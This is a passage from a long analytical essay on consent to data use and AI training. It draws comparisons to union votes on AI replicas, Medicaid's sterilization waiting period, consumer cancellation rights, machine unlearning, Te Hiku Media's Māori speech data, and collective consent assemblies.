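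The yes votes are also hard to interpret. Members voted on the whole package, which included pay rises and a plan to merge two pension funds along with the AI terms. Equity's members had to weigh the replica rules against a 9% rise in minimum television fees and, according to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026), at least 72 hours to prepare a recorded audition. An actor who hated the terms on AI training could sensibly vote yes, so her vote doesn't show that she consents to each part. Similarly, someone may accept an app's terms to get a map without wanting to share her location history. Packages are hard to avoid because each side gives way on some points to win others, but a union could at least poll its members separately on AI training before it negotiates.

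Who gets to vote also matters. In 2023 all 145,000 SAG-AFTRA members could vote, although only about 60,000 worked under the contract. In principle, radio presenters could have outvoted film actors on whether studios may replicate film actors. Equity limited its vote on scanning to people who had recently worked under the Pact agreements. This matched the people affected much better, but it left out drama students who would be asking for their first parts the following year and who are probably the easiest people to pressure into a scan.

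Joining the union is weak evidence that an actor consented in advance to its decisions, because American actors who want regular work with the major studios generally have to join it or pay it fees. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

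American law requires more than consent to justify a union's power. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the Supreme Court considered a railway union that excluded Black firemen from membership, represented them anyway, and negotiated an agreement designed to push them out of their jobs. The court held that a union with the exclusive right to bargain for a group of workers must represent all of them fairly, including those it won't admit. Majority approval, by any margin, would not have made the agreement acceptable to the men it harmed. For the same reason, a 91% vote would not excuse a replica agreement that protected stars at the expense of extras.

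### A minimum for everyone and a choice for each actor

SAG-AFTRA set minimum requirements that a studio must meet before it makes and uses a replica, and left each actor to decide whether to sign. The union doesn't have to know what a particular actor thinks about her replica appearing in a sequel after her death, or speaking Korean, because the studio has to ask her. The 18% figure would be much more worrying if the union had agreed to scans on every member's behalf.

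This division is a good answer to members who wanted stricter rules. Some called on the picket line for a complete ban on AI. They didn't get one, but each member can still refuse to be scanned, and other members can't vote to override that refusal. A member who refuses may lose the part, as could have happened without the agreement.

Other members want looser rules. An actor might happily sell unlimited use of her replica for $50,000, and resent that the studio must come back to her for every project. She generally can't sign away that protection if it's in the collective agreement, because the US Supreme Court decided in *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB*, also in 1944, that individual contracts can't waive the benefits a union has won. She can negotiate a fee above the minimum, but not a replica licence that falls below the agreed protections.

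The usual defence of binding all actors to a union agreement is that letting one actor sell unlimited use of her replica would hurt the others. Suppose ten actors audition to play a police officer, and all ten would prefer to approve each use of their replicas. If one of them offers the studio unlimited use to improve her chances, the other nine have to match her or risk losing the part. Once all ten have made the offer, none has an advantage, and all have given up the right to approve each use. An agreement that none of them can undercut lets them all keep that right.

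That argument is strong when most actors share the preference. It would be weaker if most wanted to sell and a small group of established stars wanted the rule to keep newcomers from competing. The actor with the $50,000 buyer loses real money either way. But it seems reasonable to give more weight to the loss of an actor forced to match her, who would lose control of her own face, than to the loss of the chance to make one kind of deal.

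The defence doesn't apply where the union decides alone. If an actor dies and the studio can't find anyone authorised to act for her estate, it can ask SAG-AFTRA to approve the use of her replica. The union says it will first check that the studio has tried every reasonable way to find her representative. It also plans to let members leave instructions, which would be much better evidence of what an actor wanted than the union's guess.

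AI training is a larger exception, because studios need only discuss it with the union. An individual right to refuse would be awkward here, because a scene in the thriller might have six actors, and a studio can't easily train on only five of them. If one actor refuses, either the whole scene is kept out or the other five can license her performance against her will. A union vote may be a sensible way to settle that conflict, but it should be only about the licence, and only the people whose performances the studio wants to sell should vote.

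## The wait before sterilization, and the right to change one's mind

An actor under a SAG-AFTRA agreement usually gets 48 hours' notice before a studio scans her. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for a woman's sterilization only if she signs a consent form and then waits at least 30 days. The rule has been in force since the 1970s, so researchers have had time to study which women the wait protects or obstructs.

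### The Relf sisters and the 30-day rule

In June 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee Relf, aged 12, and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Relf v. Weinberger* (2021) recounts that their mother, who could not read, signed an "X" expecting the girls to get birth control shots. The centre sued on the sisters' behalf. In his *Memorandum Opinion* on the case in March 1974, Judge Gerhard Gesell cited an estimate that federal programmes were paying to sterilize 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year. He found that officials had coerced an "indefinite number" of them by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits.

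The government's first rules after the scandal required a 72-hour wait, which it lengthened to 30 days in 1978. Under the current rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), Medicaid pays only if the patient was at least 21 and mentally competent when she consented, and if between 30 and 180 days have passed since then. If she gives birth prematurely or needs emergency abdominal surgery, 72 hours can be enough. Staff must explain the operation and its risks, and find an interpreter if she needs one. Under the consent form reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), she can change her mind at any time without losing federal benefits, which directly addresses the threats Gesell described.

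### Women who miss the operation

The days after childbirth are a convenient time for a sterilization because the woman is already in hospital. But if she signs the form at 37 weeks and gives birth at 39, Medicaid won't pay for the procedure before she goes home. She then has to find childcare and come back, perhaps after her pregnancy-related coverage has ended.

*Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023) examined records from four sites for 3,013 patients who planned to be sterilized after giving birth. Hospitals performed the operation before discharge for 52.8% of those with Medicaid and 70.8% of those with private insurance, who mostly face no waiting period. Privately insured patients still had about one and a half times the odds of getting it after the researchers adjusted for age, previous births, type of delivery and other differences.

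Missing the operation can have serious consequences. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study in which 17% of high-risk patients who could not get the operation became pregnant again within 27 months.

The wait explains only part of the gap. Of the 980 Medicaid patients who went home without the operation, 42.2% had a valid form when they gave birth, so the form wasn't what stopped them. West Virginia offers a more direct test, because in July 2020 it began using state money to pay for sterilizations that did not meet the federal wait. *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception* (Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues, 2025) compared patients at one hospital before and after the change. The share of Medicaid patients who got the operation before discharge was 55.0% in 2019 and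 54.9% in 2021. Removing the wait did not close the gap by itself, though with only 423 patients the study could have missed a modest improvement.

Hospitals also run short of operating rooms, and some doctors discourage patients. Bullington and Arora (2022), in *Fulfillment of Desired Postpartum Permanent Contraception*, point out that women of colour are less likely to get the operation than other women with the same type of insurance. More encouragingly, *Accessibility to postpartum tubal ligation after a vaginal delivery* (2022) found that hospitals can meet most requests if they organise staff to provide the operation promptly and it doesn't depend on Medicaid payment.

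Patients disagree about the wait. For *Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception*, Hartheimer, Bullington and colleagues interviewed 56 women subject to it. Thirteen approved of it, 12 disapproved, 23 had neutral or mixed views, and eight hadn't known about it. One woman signed the consent form about two weeks before she went into labour and learned of the rule only after her baby was born.

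Fifteen of the 56 changed their minds about being sterilized. Unsurprisingly, the women who disapproved of the wait were all among the other 41. We can't tell from the interviews how many of the 15 would have gone ahead and regretted it if there had been no wait.

### The argument over shortening the wait

The National Health Law Program's *Information Collection Request on Consent for Sterilization Form* (2022) urged the government to keep the consent form but make it easier to read. Dozens of organisations signed the letter, which argues that coercion continues. As recently as 2017 and 2018, judges in Tennessee and Oklahoma offered shorter sentences to people with addictions who agreed to sterilization. California's state auditor found that at least 39 of 144 sterilizations of women in the state's prisons were done without lawful consent.

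A year later, one of the signatories, the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access, recommended cutting the wait to 72 hours, the same length as in 1974. Its *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023) argues that the 30-day wait burdens Medicaid patients but not women with private insurance, and cannot guarantee informed consent anyway. It also recommends lowering the minimum age to 18 and letting a signed form remain valid for a year. Some people the coalition consulted feared that changing the form without improving consent more widely could increase coercion. In June 2025, the health department asked to keep using the existing form for three more years (Federal Register, 2025).

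The complaint about unequal treatment is a good one, but it doesn't settle how long the wait should be. California treats women equally by requiring a wait whether they have Medicaid or private insurance. Defenders of the federal rule can also say that it covers poor women because they were the ones officials threatened.

There is little evidence that the rule has prevented coercion. Woskie and Turner, in *Reduced health insurance payments for hospital births had a bigger impact* (2026), compared American sterilization trends with those of similar countries. They found that the reforms after the Relf case slowed the rise in sterilization but didn't reverse it. They also found no meaningful shift among younger Black women in the South, who were most at risk. But national rates include both coerced and wanted operations, so the reforms could have replaced some coerced operations with wanted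 ones without changing the total.

A 30-day wait seems hard to justify for a woman who has discussed sterilization throughout her pregnancy. A 72-hour wait would still give women time to reconsider if they signed during labour or were bullied into signing at a single appointment. It would not have protected the California prisoners whose doctors ignored the consent rules, but the longer wait didn't protect them either.

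### Buying first and cancelling later

Consumer law more often lets people go ahead at once and cancel afterwards. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys from a business online, by telephone or on her doorstep generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The customer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the business must send her an acknowledgement. Before then, a customer who bought with one click might have had to search for an email address to cancel.

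The right to withdraw has an exception for digital content. A customer who downloads a film loses the right if she expressly agrees that the download can start immediately and acknowledges that she is giving up the right. The exception exists because she can't give back a film she has watched. But it means that the protection disappears when the transaction becomes hard to undo, often because she ticked a box at the checkout.

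The directive also covers many digital services that people get in exchange for personal data rather than money. If a customer withdraws, the GDPR governs her personal data, such as a recording of her voice. The business must generally stop using other content she created on the service, but it can keep using content that it has combined with other data and could separate only with disproportionate effort. An AI company could argue that a trained model fits this exception. The 14-day right doesn't help actors who sell their likenesses to avatar companies, because it protects only people who buy from a business.

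American buyers rarely use similar rights. Since the 1970s, federal rules have given people three days to cancel many doorstep sales, and other laws create cooling-off periods for particular products. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to offer such rights, and most reported that few or no customers cancelled. Sovern concluded that the protection from written notices was largely illusory. Some customers were no doubt happy with what they bought, and some sellers may have behaved better because customers could cancel. Still, after forty years of high-pressure selling, one would expect more cancellations if people understood the right and found it easy to use.

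### Which mistakes time can correct

A wait and a right to cancel differ in what happens when a person does nothing. A woman who never returns to the hospital isn't sterilized, but a man who forgets to cancel his order for new windows has to pay for them. The wait therefore protects people who are busy or embarrassed much better, but it is much worse for people who really want to go ahead and miss an appointment.

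A waiting period and a right to change one's mind can both correct haste. They also help with pressure that ends when the salesman leaves. California makes couples wait seven days before signing a prenuptial agreement, which may help a bride who felt rushed by a lawyer, but perhaps not one whose fiancé raises the subject every evening. A woman facing prison still has the same reason to accept sterilization after a thirty-day wait.

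A right to cancel often handles surprises better than a waiting period, because the buyer can try the product before deciding whether to keep it. She might find within a week that a kettle leaks, whereas sterilization can't be tried temporarily. Some surprises emerge too late for either safeguard to help. Adam Coy discovered months after licensing his avatar that it was predicting disasters.

A waiting period does little to correct a misunderstanding. A patient who thinks that doctors can easily reverse a sterilization will probably still think so a month later, unless somebody talks to her. The National Health Law Program cites a randomised trial in which a simpler version of the consent form improved women's understanding that the operation is permanent, and 94% of participants preferred it. A simpler form would help patients however long they had to wait.

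A waiting period also doesn't make a person need money less. Connor Yeates signed with Synthesia because he needed the money, and two more weeks without it would hardly have made the fee less attractive. A right to cancel wouldn't have helped him much either if he had to return money he had already spent.

Even a month is short compared with the time it can take to regret a permanent choice. In a large American study published in 1999, about 20% of women sterilized at 30 or younger expressed regret within 14 years, compared with about 6% of those sterilized after 30. A 30-day wait gives a woman time to notice doubts about the decision, but she still can't foresee later changes in her life, such as remarrying.

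### Withdrawing from an AI model

If a person refuses before a company collects her data, the company has nothing to delete. If she withdraws after collection but before training, the company can delete her data and any copies it gave to contractors, and no model will have learned from it.

There is good evidence that leaving data out works better than removing its effects later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological weapons out of the text used to train several language models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training, far more than models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers filtered a whole subject rather than one person's data, but the practical lesson also applies to withdrawal, which works better before training than after.

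After training, the company can still leave the recording out of the next model, but the current one is harder to change. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have their own copies and the company can't recall them. Even a perfect method of removing the recording's effects would fix only the company's copy.

Withdrawal from training also may not stop someone from cloning a voice. Many speech models can imitate a speaker from a clip of a few seconds, even if they never trained on that speaker's recordings. A woman who wants no replica of herself therefore needs the company to block cloning of her voice as well as leave her out of the training data. It is easier to switch off a particular replica or revoke an AI agent's authority to make further purchases.

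### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as though the company had trained it without the recording. One way to do this is to plan for deletion from the start. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into portions, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove a recording's influence, the company retrains only the model that learned from it. With 20 portions, that means repeating roughly a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, which can make the answers worse, and developers don't normally build large language models this way.

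The cheaper methods start from a finished model. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. A simple unlearning method does the reverse for the data that it should forget, while continuing ordinary training on other data so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. In effect, the developer tries to minimise

error on the data to keep − λ × error on the data to forget,

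where λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. If λ is too low, the model remembers, and if it is too high, the model starts to produce nonsense.

Recent tests suggest that these methods often hide information instead of removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined language models that had apparently forgotten selected text. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%.

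In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu and colleagues recovered unlearned material by briefly training models on loosely related text. For example, training on general public information about Harry Potter could help a model reproduce passages from the books word for word. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can do this without asking the company.

Work on voices has been more promising. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Taesoo Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained a speech model so that, when given a clip of a particular speaker, it answered in varying other voices. It could still imitate other speakers. This would help a voice actor who wants to stop a company's customers from cloning her voice. But the retraining teaches the model not to imitate her, which isn't the same as undoing what it learned from her recordings. The company also needs samples of her voice to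 do it.

### When regulators order deletion

American regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, which it switched on by default for most of them, and had kept photos it promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos.

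The FTC had imposed a similar requirement on Cambridge Analytica in 2019 over data harvested from Facebook users. In 2022 it imposed one on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, whose diet app had allegedly collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and had failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The order also barred Amazon from using recordings subject to deletion to create or improve its products.

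These orders give companies a strong reason to check consent before training, since they can lose the model as well as the data. They do much less for someone who agreed freely and later changed her mind, because the company did nothing unlawful. A regulator would also be reluctant to destroy a model that learned from millions of people because of one person's recording. If copies of the weights are already public, an order against the company can't retrieve them.

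### One recording, with and without a wait

Suppose a woman records three hours of speech on 1 March and signs a form allowing a company to train a speech model on the recording. On 9 March her brother asks who will be able to use the model. She hadn't thought about this, doesn't like the answer, and withdraws her consent.

| Date | With a 14-day wait | Without a wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She signs, and the company stores her recording separately | She signs, and the company adds her recording to its training data |
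| 3 March | The company trains on other recordings | Training begins on her recording |
| 9 March | She withdraws, and the company deletes a recording that no model has used | She withdraws, and the company deletes the recording, but the model has already learned from it |
| 15 March | The wait would have ended | Training finishes |
| 2 April | The company publishes a model that never learned from her | The company publishes a model that did, and can't recall the copies |

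Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so even without the wait, the company could go back on 9 March to the copy from 3 March and start again without her recording. That would waste six days of computing, which a company might accept after a scandal but probably not for one volunteer.

If her brother had asked on 20 March, the wait would have made no difference, because training on her recording would already have started. The company could learn of some later doubts by writing to her again before it publishes the weights. Knodel and colleagues list managing consent over time among the things AI services need to plan for, and a reminder at that stage would take little effort. But the reminder would be honest only if the company were prepared to hold back the model or retrain it.

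The woman in this example loses very little by waiting. If she still wants to take part on 15 March, her recording can go into the next training run, whereas a pregnant woman can't postpone the birth until her form becomes valid. The most serious objection to the Medicaid rule therefore has little force here. She may still need the fee now, for example to pay rent. The company could pay her for the recording session on 1 March, whatever she later decides, and pay the training fee when the wait ends.

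It should also ask her for a second yes on 15 March. If it treated silence as agreement, the wait would become a right to cancel that most people forget they have, a pattern familiar to Sovern's sellers. Someone who is expecting a fee is unlikely to ignore the request.

### Whether permanence calls for more than a warning

Consent to something irreversible doesn't seem to need a higher standard just because the person can't correct a mistake. People often make irreversible choices without formal safeguards. A man who tells a colleague a secret can't make her forget it, and nobody thinks he needed a cooling-off period. If a company wants to train a model on someone's restaurant reviews, a plain sentence saying that it can't remove them from a finished model seems enough.

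Refusing can be irreversible too, since a woman who misses her sterilization may have a child she didn't plan. A rule that requires more and more proof of her consent protects her from a sterilization she might regret but raises the risk of an unplanned child.

AI training is different in this respect, because someone who says no today can usually say yes next month. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar point about building on wilderness. If a choice can't be undone and better information may arrive, waiting has value even for someone who isn't especially cautious. The woman with the recording got better information from her brother within eight days.

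It therefore seems reasonable to demand more than a warning when the harm could be serious as well as permanent, as with a voice recording that will go into a model with public weights. The company should ask the speaker what will happen if she changes her mind after publication, correct her if she gets it wrong, and then make her wait. A voice actor who has done this five times might fairly find the procedure tiresome, so she could waive the wait for later recordings on the same terms, which she has already had time to think about. If the company changed the terms, it would have to start again.

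## Māori speech data and consent by a community

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, asked the community as well as individual speakers for permission when it taught computers te reo, the Māori language. If few people speak a language, a company can use one speaker's recordings to build products that it sells to the other speakers, who had no part in her decision to share them. Te Hiku Media wanted to avoid this.

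### How Te Hiku gathered the recordings

In 1867 New Zealand required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and teachers shamed or beat pupils who spoke te reo. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the share of te reo speakers among Māori later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. The government made te reo an official language in 1987 and then began funding tribal radio stations. Te Hiku, which opened in 1990, belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to a media release from the public broadcaster RNZ (2024).

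After two decades on air, the station had a large archive of spoken te reo, including a recording of the grandmother of its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones. Jones asked the local tribes for permission to digitise the archive, and they agreed. He and Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer, didn't want Facebook or YouTube to acquire rights over the recordings, so Te Hiku built its own website to host them.

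In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and publish transcripts for learners. Few people knew te reo well enough to transcribe the interviews, so the team decided to build a speech recognition model, which needed many hours of speech matched with text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station to read phrases aloud.

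The elders alone could not supply enough speech, so Te Hiku contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. The first model was 86% accurate. By 2026, Te Hiku had a system that was 92% accurate for te reo and 82% accurate for bilingual speech, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

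### What Te Hiku promised

Komene remembers Te Hiku telling contributors that it would look after the recordings as a guardian, but that "you still own your audio". Te Hiku put the recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. An outside organisation gets access to the data only if it agrees to respect Māori values, stay within what the contributors consented to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. Data scientists who join Te Hiku must ask before they try something new with the recordings. Jones says the station has let some go because they only wanted the data.

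Komene, like a biobank donor, accepted a guardian with a stated purpose without knowing every project it would take on. However, a phrase like "Māori values" leaves that guardian a lot of discretion.

Te Hiku Media has also written versions of the licence for particular tools. Under the version for its transcription service, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian, and no one may use the service to build Māori data sets or language models.

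Duolingo, the language-learning company, wanted similar data and sought to work with Māori speakers. An American translation company asked speakers and academics for voice recordings. Jones and Mahelona objected that such companies would profit from te reo and then charge Māori for the products. "Data is the new land," Jones told the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, comparing the companies' requests to the colonial confiscation of Māori land.

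This refusal has limits because a licence binds only those who accept it, and a company can copy te reo from public websites without accepting one. In 2022 no other organisation had used Te Hiku's licence, and it was unclear whether Te Hiku could enforce it. The title of Te Hiku's critique of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recognition model, calls the model a "case study in Colonisation". In Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025), the technology ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru says of te reo that "the corporates, everyone's had our language".

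New projects are following Te Hiku's approach. In 2026 the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan was keeping a te reo voice model from public release while he talked to the three iwi of a woman named Katipa. He thinks the iwi should be the model's guardians, not his university. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power, so the iwi would eventually need another way to pay for these.

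*Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (Tukaki, 2026) reported in July that New Zealand's privacy regulator wants privacy protection to recognise Māori perspectives on data. At a summit in November, the technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori should treat information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Her view is more consistent with Te Hiku's guardianship than with its promise that contributors still own their audio.

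### Free, prior and informed consent

Under international standards, an Indigenous people can give or refuse consent as a group. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, governments should seek free, prior and informed consent before they approve projects on Indigenous land or pass laws that affect Indigenous peoples. "Free" means that nobody coerces or manipulates the community. "Prior" means that the request comes early enough to change the plan, and "informed" means that the community learns the plan's purpose, scale and likely effects. The community decides through its own institutions, such as a council or a gathering of elders.

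The declaration also says that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions. But it isn't a binding treaty, and governments disagree about whether "consent" gives a community a veto. When the United States endorsed the declaration in 2010, it said it understood the term to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. Under that reading, a community has less power than a patient, who can refuse an operation.

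The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, applied similar ideas to data in 2019. Its CARE principles are:

- **Collective benefit**: the community should gain from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control**: the community should be able to govern how others collect and use the data.
- **Responsibility**: people who work with the data should be able to show how they support the community.
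- **Ethics**: the community's rights and wellbeing should guide decisions, including decisions about future uses.

The alliance wrote them partly in response to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. In 2022, anyone could download the recordings volunteers gave to Common Voice, a project of the non-profit Mozilla, and use them for any purpose. A volunteer might happily agree to that, but her community would have no authority over who builds products from its language. Mozilla has explored a licence closer to Te Hiku's.

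Te Hiku followed much of this approach. It asked the tribes for permission before digitising the archive and the elders before running the competition. The community's permission did not replace individual consent, because each contributor still chose whether to record anything. The Havasupai donors had neither safeguard when researchers used their blood to study the tribe's origins.

### How one person's data affects another

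In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the problem extends well beyond Indigenous communities. Companies, she says, collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. Data law mostly deals with the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data, and largely ignores the "horizontal" relations between her and everyone else the data affects.

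In one of her examples, a former gang member called Adam posts photos of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts. He regrets his past and labels the tattoos as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and uses the photos to train a tattoo-recognition system for the police, who detain a man named Ben because he has the same tattoo. If the police had photographed Adam in custody, a right to refuse might have protected both men, because Adam would probably have used it. But he shared the photos willingly and approves of the result, so strengthening his right to refuse would not protect Ben.

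Viljoen also cites Cambridge Analytica, which collected data from 270,000 people who installed a Facebook app and, through them, the profiles of about 87 million users, more than 300 for each person who installed it.

She argues convincingly that Adam's consent can't settle whether the company or the police wrong Ben, because Adam can consent only for himself. But it doesn't follow that Ben, or a group they both belong to, should have a say over Adam's photos. Medical researchers learned from volunteers that smoking causes lung cancer, and can now infer something about every smoker's health, yet few people think the other smokers should have had a veto.

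### A worked example with two sisters

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of how this problem affects the price of data. One user's data helps a company predict another user's characteristics, so the second user will sell their own data for less. In a simplified version of the model, two people can both agree freely, with full knowledge of the facts, and both end up worse off.

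Suppose a company wants to know the health-risk scores of two sisters, Ruth and Nina. Each values keeping her score completely private at 10, and values partial privacy in proportion. Their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Measure the scores on a scale where the company's initial uncertainty about each sister, expressed as a variance, is 1. If Ruth reveals her score, the variance that remains in the company's best prediction of Nina's score is

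1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

The company has removed 64% of its uncertainty about Nina without asking her. Refusing to sell would protect only the remaining 36%, which is worth 3.6 to her, so she will accept 3.6 for her data. Ruth will accept 3.6 for the same reason if she expects Nina to sell. The company then knows both scores, and each sister has received 3.6 for privacy that she valued at 10.

| Who sells for 3.6 | Ruth's overall result | Nina's overall result |
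|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ruth | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Both | −6.4 | −6.4 |

Once Ruth sells, Nina is 6.4 worse off whatever she does, so an offer of 3.7 would make selling her better choice. The sisters could avoid the loss if both refused, and each has good reason to refuse as long as she trusts the other to. But the company can break that agreement by offering Ruth slightly more than 10 and Nina slightly more than 3.6. Ruth then comes out slightly ahead, and Nina still loses almost 6.4.

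The company can profit even if it values the data less than the sisters value their privacy. If each score is worth 4 to the company, it can buy both for 3.6 each and gain information worth 8, while the sisters lose privacy worth 20. With a correlation of 0.95, the price would fall below 1.

Real data is rarely this exact, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume it contains random errors. If those errors have the same variance as the scores, their formula gives a price of 5 when only one sister sells. When both sell, each receives about 2.75 and loses privacy worth about 5.95. The errors make the effect smaller, but both sisters still lose more than they receive.

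Nina's consent seems valid, since she understood the offer and nobody threatened her, but it covers only the use of her own data. She never agreed to the prediction the company made from Ruth's data, and that prediction caused most of her loss. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people care little about privacy, because they may be selling only the privacy that remains after others have shared their data.

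The example also assumes that the company's knowledge harms the sisters. If Nina wanted a doctor to spot an illness early, Ruth would help her by sharing. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes cases where people share too little because information that would benefit consumers is unprofitable to collect.

Te Hiku's competition shows how few speakers a company might need to model a language. New Zealand's 2023 census counted more than 200,000 speakers of te reo, so the 2,500 contributors were about 1% of them. If a similar number had sold their recordings to a translation company, the company could have built a model of te reo regardless of what the other speakers wanted. Those speakers would have lost a say over their language more than their privacy, but a person can't prevent either loss by withholding her own data.

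### Letting an assembly decide

If people can protect themselves only by refusing as a group, they need a way to make that decision collectively. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public decide whether companies may use data for a particular purpose. The proposal is based on citizens' assemblies, such as those Ireland held on abortion and same-sex marriage.

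A regulator or a company would submit a written request describing the proposed use, the reasons for it and its possible effects. A neutral body, perhaps the national data protection authority, would run the assembly. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members by lot from the volunteers so that they match the population on characteristics such as age and gender. Kyi and colleagues would also try to match the population's attitudes to privacy, and hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns.

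The members would hear from the companies, independent lawyers, technical experts and campaigners, and could question all of them. They would then discuss the request with a facilitator, both in small groups and as a full assembly. They could accept it, reject it or set conditions, such as a limit on how long companies keep the data. The assembly would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members supported. A new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

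Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to pay several online platforms for their users' photos and train an image generator on them. The users agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before anyone expected such a use. Some have since deleted their accounts, and many photos show people who never had an account.

The data protection authority surveys several thousand people and invites a random selection of them to an assembly, including some who never uploaded photos. It also convenes a separate assembly of women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed them. The start-up and the platforms explain how they would train the model and what it is for, and independent experts describe the law and the risks. Members ask what the model could produce and what would prevent misuse.

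In the story, the assembly refuses, mainly because the users' original consent did not cover a technology they could not have foreseen. The researchers asked an expert on such assemblies to check that their scenarios were realistic, but no consent assembly has ever met. Nobody yet knows whether members would understand the technology well enough, whether companies could sway them, or whether the people bound by their decision would accept it.

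In one study of other citizens' assemblies that Kyi and colleagues cite, 90% of proposals had the support of more than 70% of members. But organisers can choose which proposals to put to a vote, and people may agree more easily about a national climate policy than about photos of themselves.

The threshold could also favour the start-up. If 70 of 100 members wanted to reject its request, the assembly would make no recommendation and the existing rule would still apply. The start-up could then train on the photos if the law already allowed it.

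### Who speaks for a community

Te Hiku could ask the local tribes about their own archive, but te reo has speakers all over New Zealand and abroad. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru argues that the language does not belong to one person, one iwi or even Māori as a whole. Te Hiku had accused the translation company Lionbridge of colonising te reo. Taiuru replies that both organisations were helping to revive the language, and that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise it. He also praises Te Hiku's work.

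The criticism about competition is fair, because a rule that nobody may use Te Hiku's transcription service to build Māori language models protects Te Hiku from rivals as well as protecting Māori control. Te Hiku can answer that its licence covers its own recordings and tools, and doesn't stop anyone from speaking te reo, teaching it or recording it for Lionbridge. Te Hiku has strong authority over the tribes' archive because the tribes gave it permission, but its authority over the whole language is weak because nobody could give it that permission.

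An assembly chosen by lot avoids self-appointed leaders, but its members have even less authority from the people they represent. A union member can at least vote on the agreement that binds her, even if few do, whereas Nina didn't choose the assembly's members and can't remove them. The random draw is also less representative than it sounds. If an organiser invites 20,000 people and 1,000 volunteer, all the members come from the 5% willing to give up their time to discuss data.

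An assembly's decision is therefore better understood as a kind of public regulation than as Nina's consent. It might still be a good decision, and better informed than the one she would have made with a click. But a company that relies on it should not claim that she agreed.

### Members who disagree

Kyi and colleagues would let individuals opt out of a collective decision. That helps a person who doesn't want a company to use her own photos, but it may do little to prevent predictions about her, as in the sisters' example. If the assembly approves the use of health-risk scores and only Nina opts out, the company can still learn 64% of what it wanted to know about her from Ruth's data. Protecting Nina fully would mean overruling Ruth, who may want to share.

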